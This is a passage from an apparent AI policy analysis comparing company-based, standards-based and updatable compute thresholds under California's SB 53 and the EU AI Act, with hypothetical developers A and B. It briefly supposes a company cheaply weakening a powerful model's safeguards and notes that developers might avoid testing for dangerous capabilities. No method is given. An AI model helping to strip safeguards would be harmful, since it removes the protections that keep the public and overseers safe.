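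They argue that some risks do not come from a model, such as a developer failing to protect a valuable training method from spies or to check its staff. The approach also suits a company whose in-house model helps to invent more efficient training methods. Under a compute threshold, legislators would have to decide whether a small model built with those methods should count because a large model helped to invent them.

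SB 53 is already partly company-based, since it has a test for company revenue. But its main duties still concern frontier models, so they don't cover A's released model. A spending test could also cover the laboratory described earlier, which has $400 million in revenue, if its investors were paying for more than $1 billion of research a year.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53's sponsors drew on, opposes this kind of test. The report, written by a working group convened by the state's governor, calls general developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did. Such thresholds can also catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, likewise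 prefer compute thresholds combined with other measures.

A test based on AI spending would not count a supermarket's grocery sales, so it avoids the second problem but not the first. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, regulating large companies will not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer for the rest. They still think the largest developers would need rules of their own. They are less worried that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries, since courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

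B shows how much the first problem matters, because a company that spends a few million dollars weakening a powerful model's safeguards would be far below the threshold. Company-based rules therefore make more sense as an addition to model-based rules than as a replacement for them.

Someone would also have to enforce such rules. According to Lawfare, US executive branch officials have been considering a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to obey. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. Legislators would still have to define "frontier developer" to decide who belongs.

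#### A European standard for general-purpose models

The AI Act has always allowed the Commission to ask CEN and CENELEC for a harmonised standard for GPAI models, but Parliament and the Council did not order one in the Omnibus. They told the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but only to help companies comply with the high-risk rules and EU product laws together.

A harmonised standard would give A a presumption of conformity, which the Code of Practice cannot. It would not settle whether the Act covers the in-house model, and could not make B a provider, because it has to follow the Act's definitions.

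The best objection is that standards take too long. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems gained legal effect more than three years after the Commission's original request, and a frontier developer's methods could change several times in that period. The Code is easier to revise, so waiting seems reasonable as long as the Commission keeps it up to date.

#### Thresholds that regulators can update

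Arnold and Bernardo say updating may be the most important element of an AI policy, because any fixed threshold will eventually cover the wrong models. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to write a definition based on capabilities and revise it regularly.

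California considered something similar and rejected it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered, according to a committee analysis published by the California Legislature. In 2025, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by replacing that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

Arnold and Bernardo identify three worries about such powers: companies cannot plan if the rules keep changing, an agency may extend the law far beyond what legislators intended, and it may lack the expertise to choose well. They recommend scheduled reviews, enough expert staff and a clause that keeps future changes within the law's original purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that Congress write the basic definition and let an agency fill in and update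 the details. The agency's version could clarify the statute but not override it.

The EU already has a system for updating its threshold. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a type of secondary law, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to using this power, so giving a regulator the power to update a threshold does not ensure that it will.

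Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a capability-based definition would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them triggered the law. Capabilities are also hardest to judge during training. Keeping compute as the first filter reduces both problems, since developers would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests another option, with one threshold for general capability and others for specific kinds of risk. The risk thresholds could apply to a narrow biology model that the frontier laws do not cover because it is not general enough.

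For B, the relevant number is the one-third threshold, which is easier to change than any of these because it comes from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission could lower it, or add a separate test for changes to safeguards, without a delegated act. California would need a new statute to cover B at all.

### Allocation gaps

None of the five proposals would do much to close an allocation gap, where a company has a duty it cannot perform without someone else's help. B would still need A's test results even if every law defined "provider" identically.

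The Omnibus dealt with this more directly by adding breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the infringements that authorities can fine. Those provisions contain the duties to help a new provider and to agree on information and access in writing. A therefore has a financial reason to cooperate when B builds a high-risk tool on A's model. The exception remains for original providers that clearly ruled out high-risk uses.
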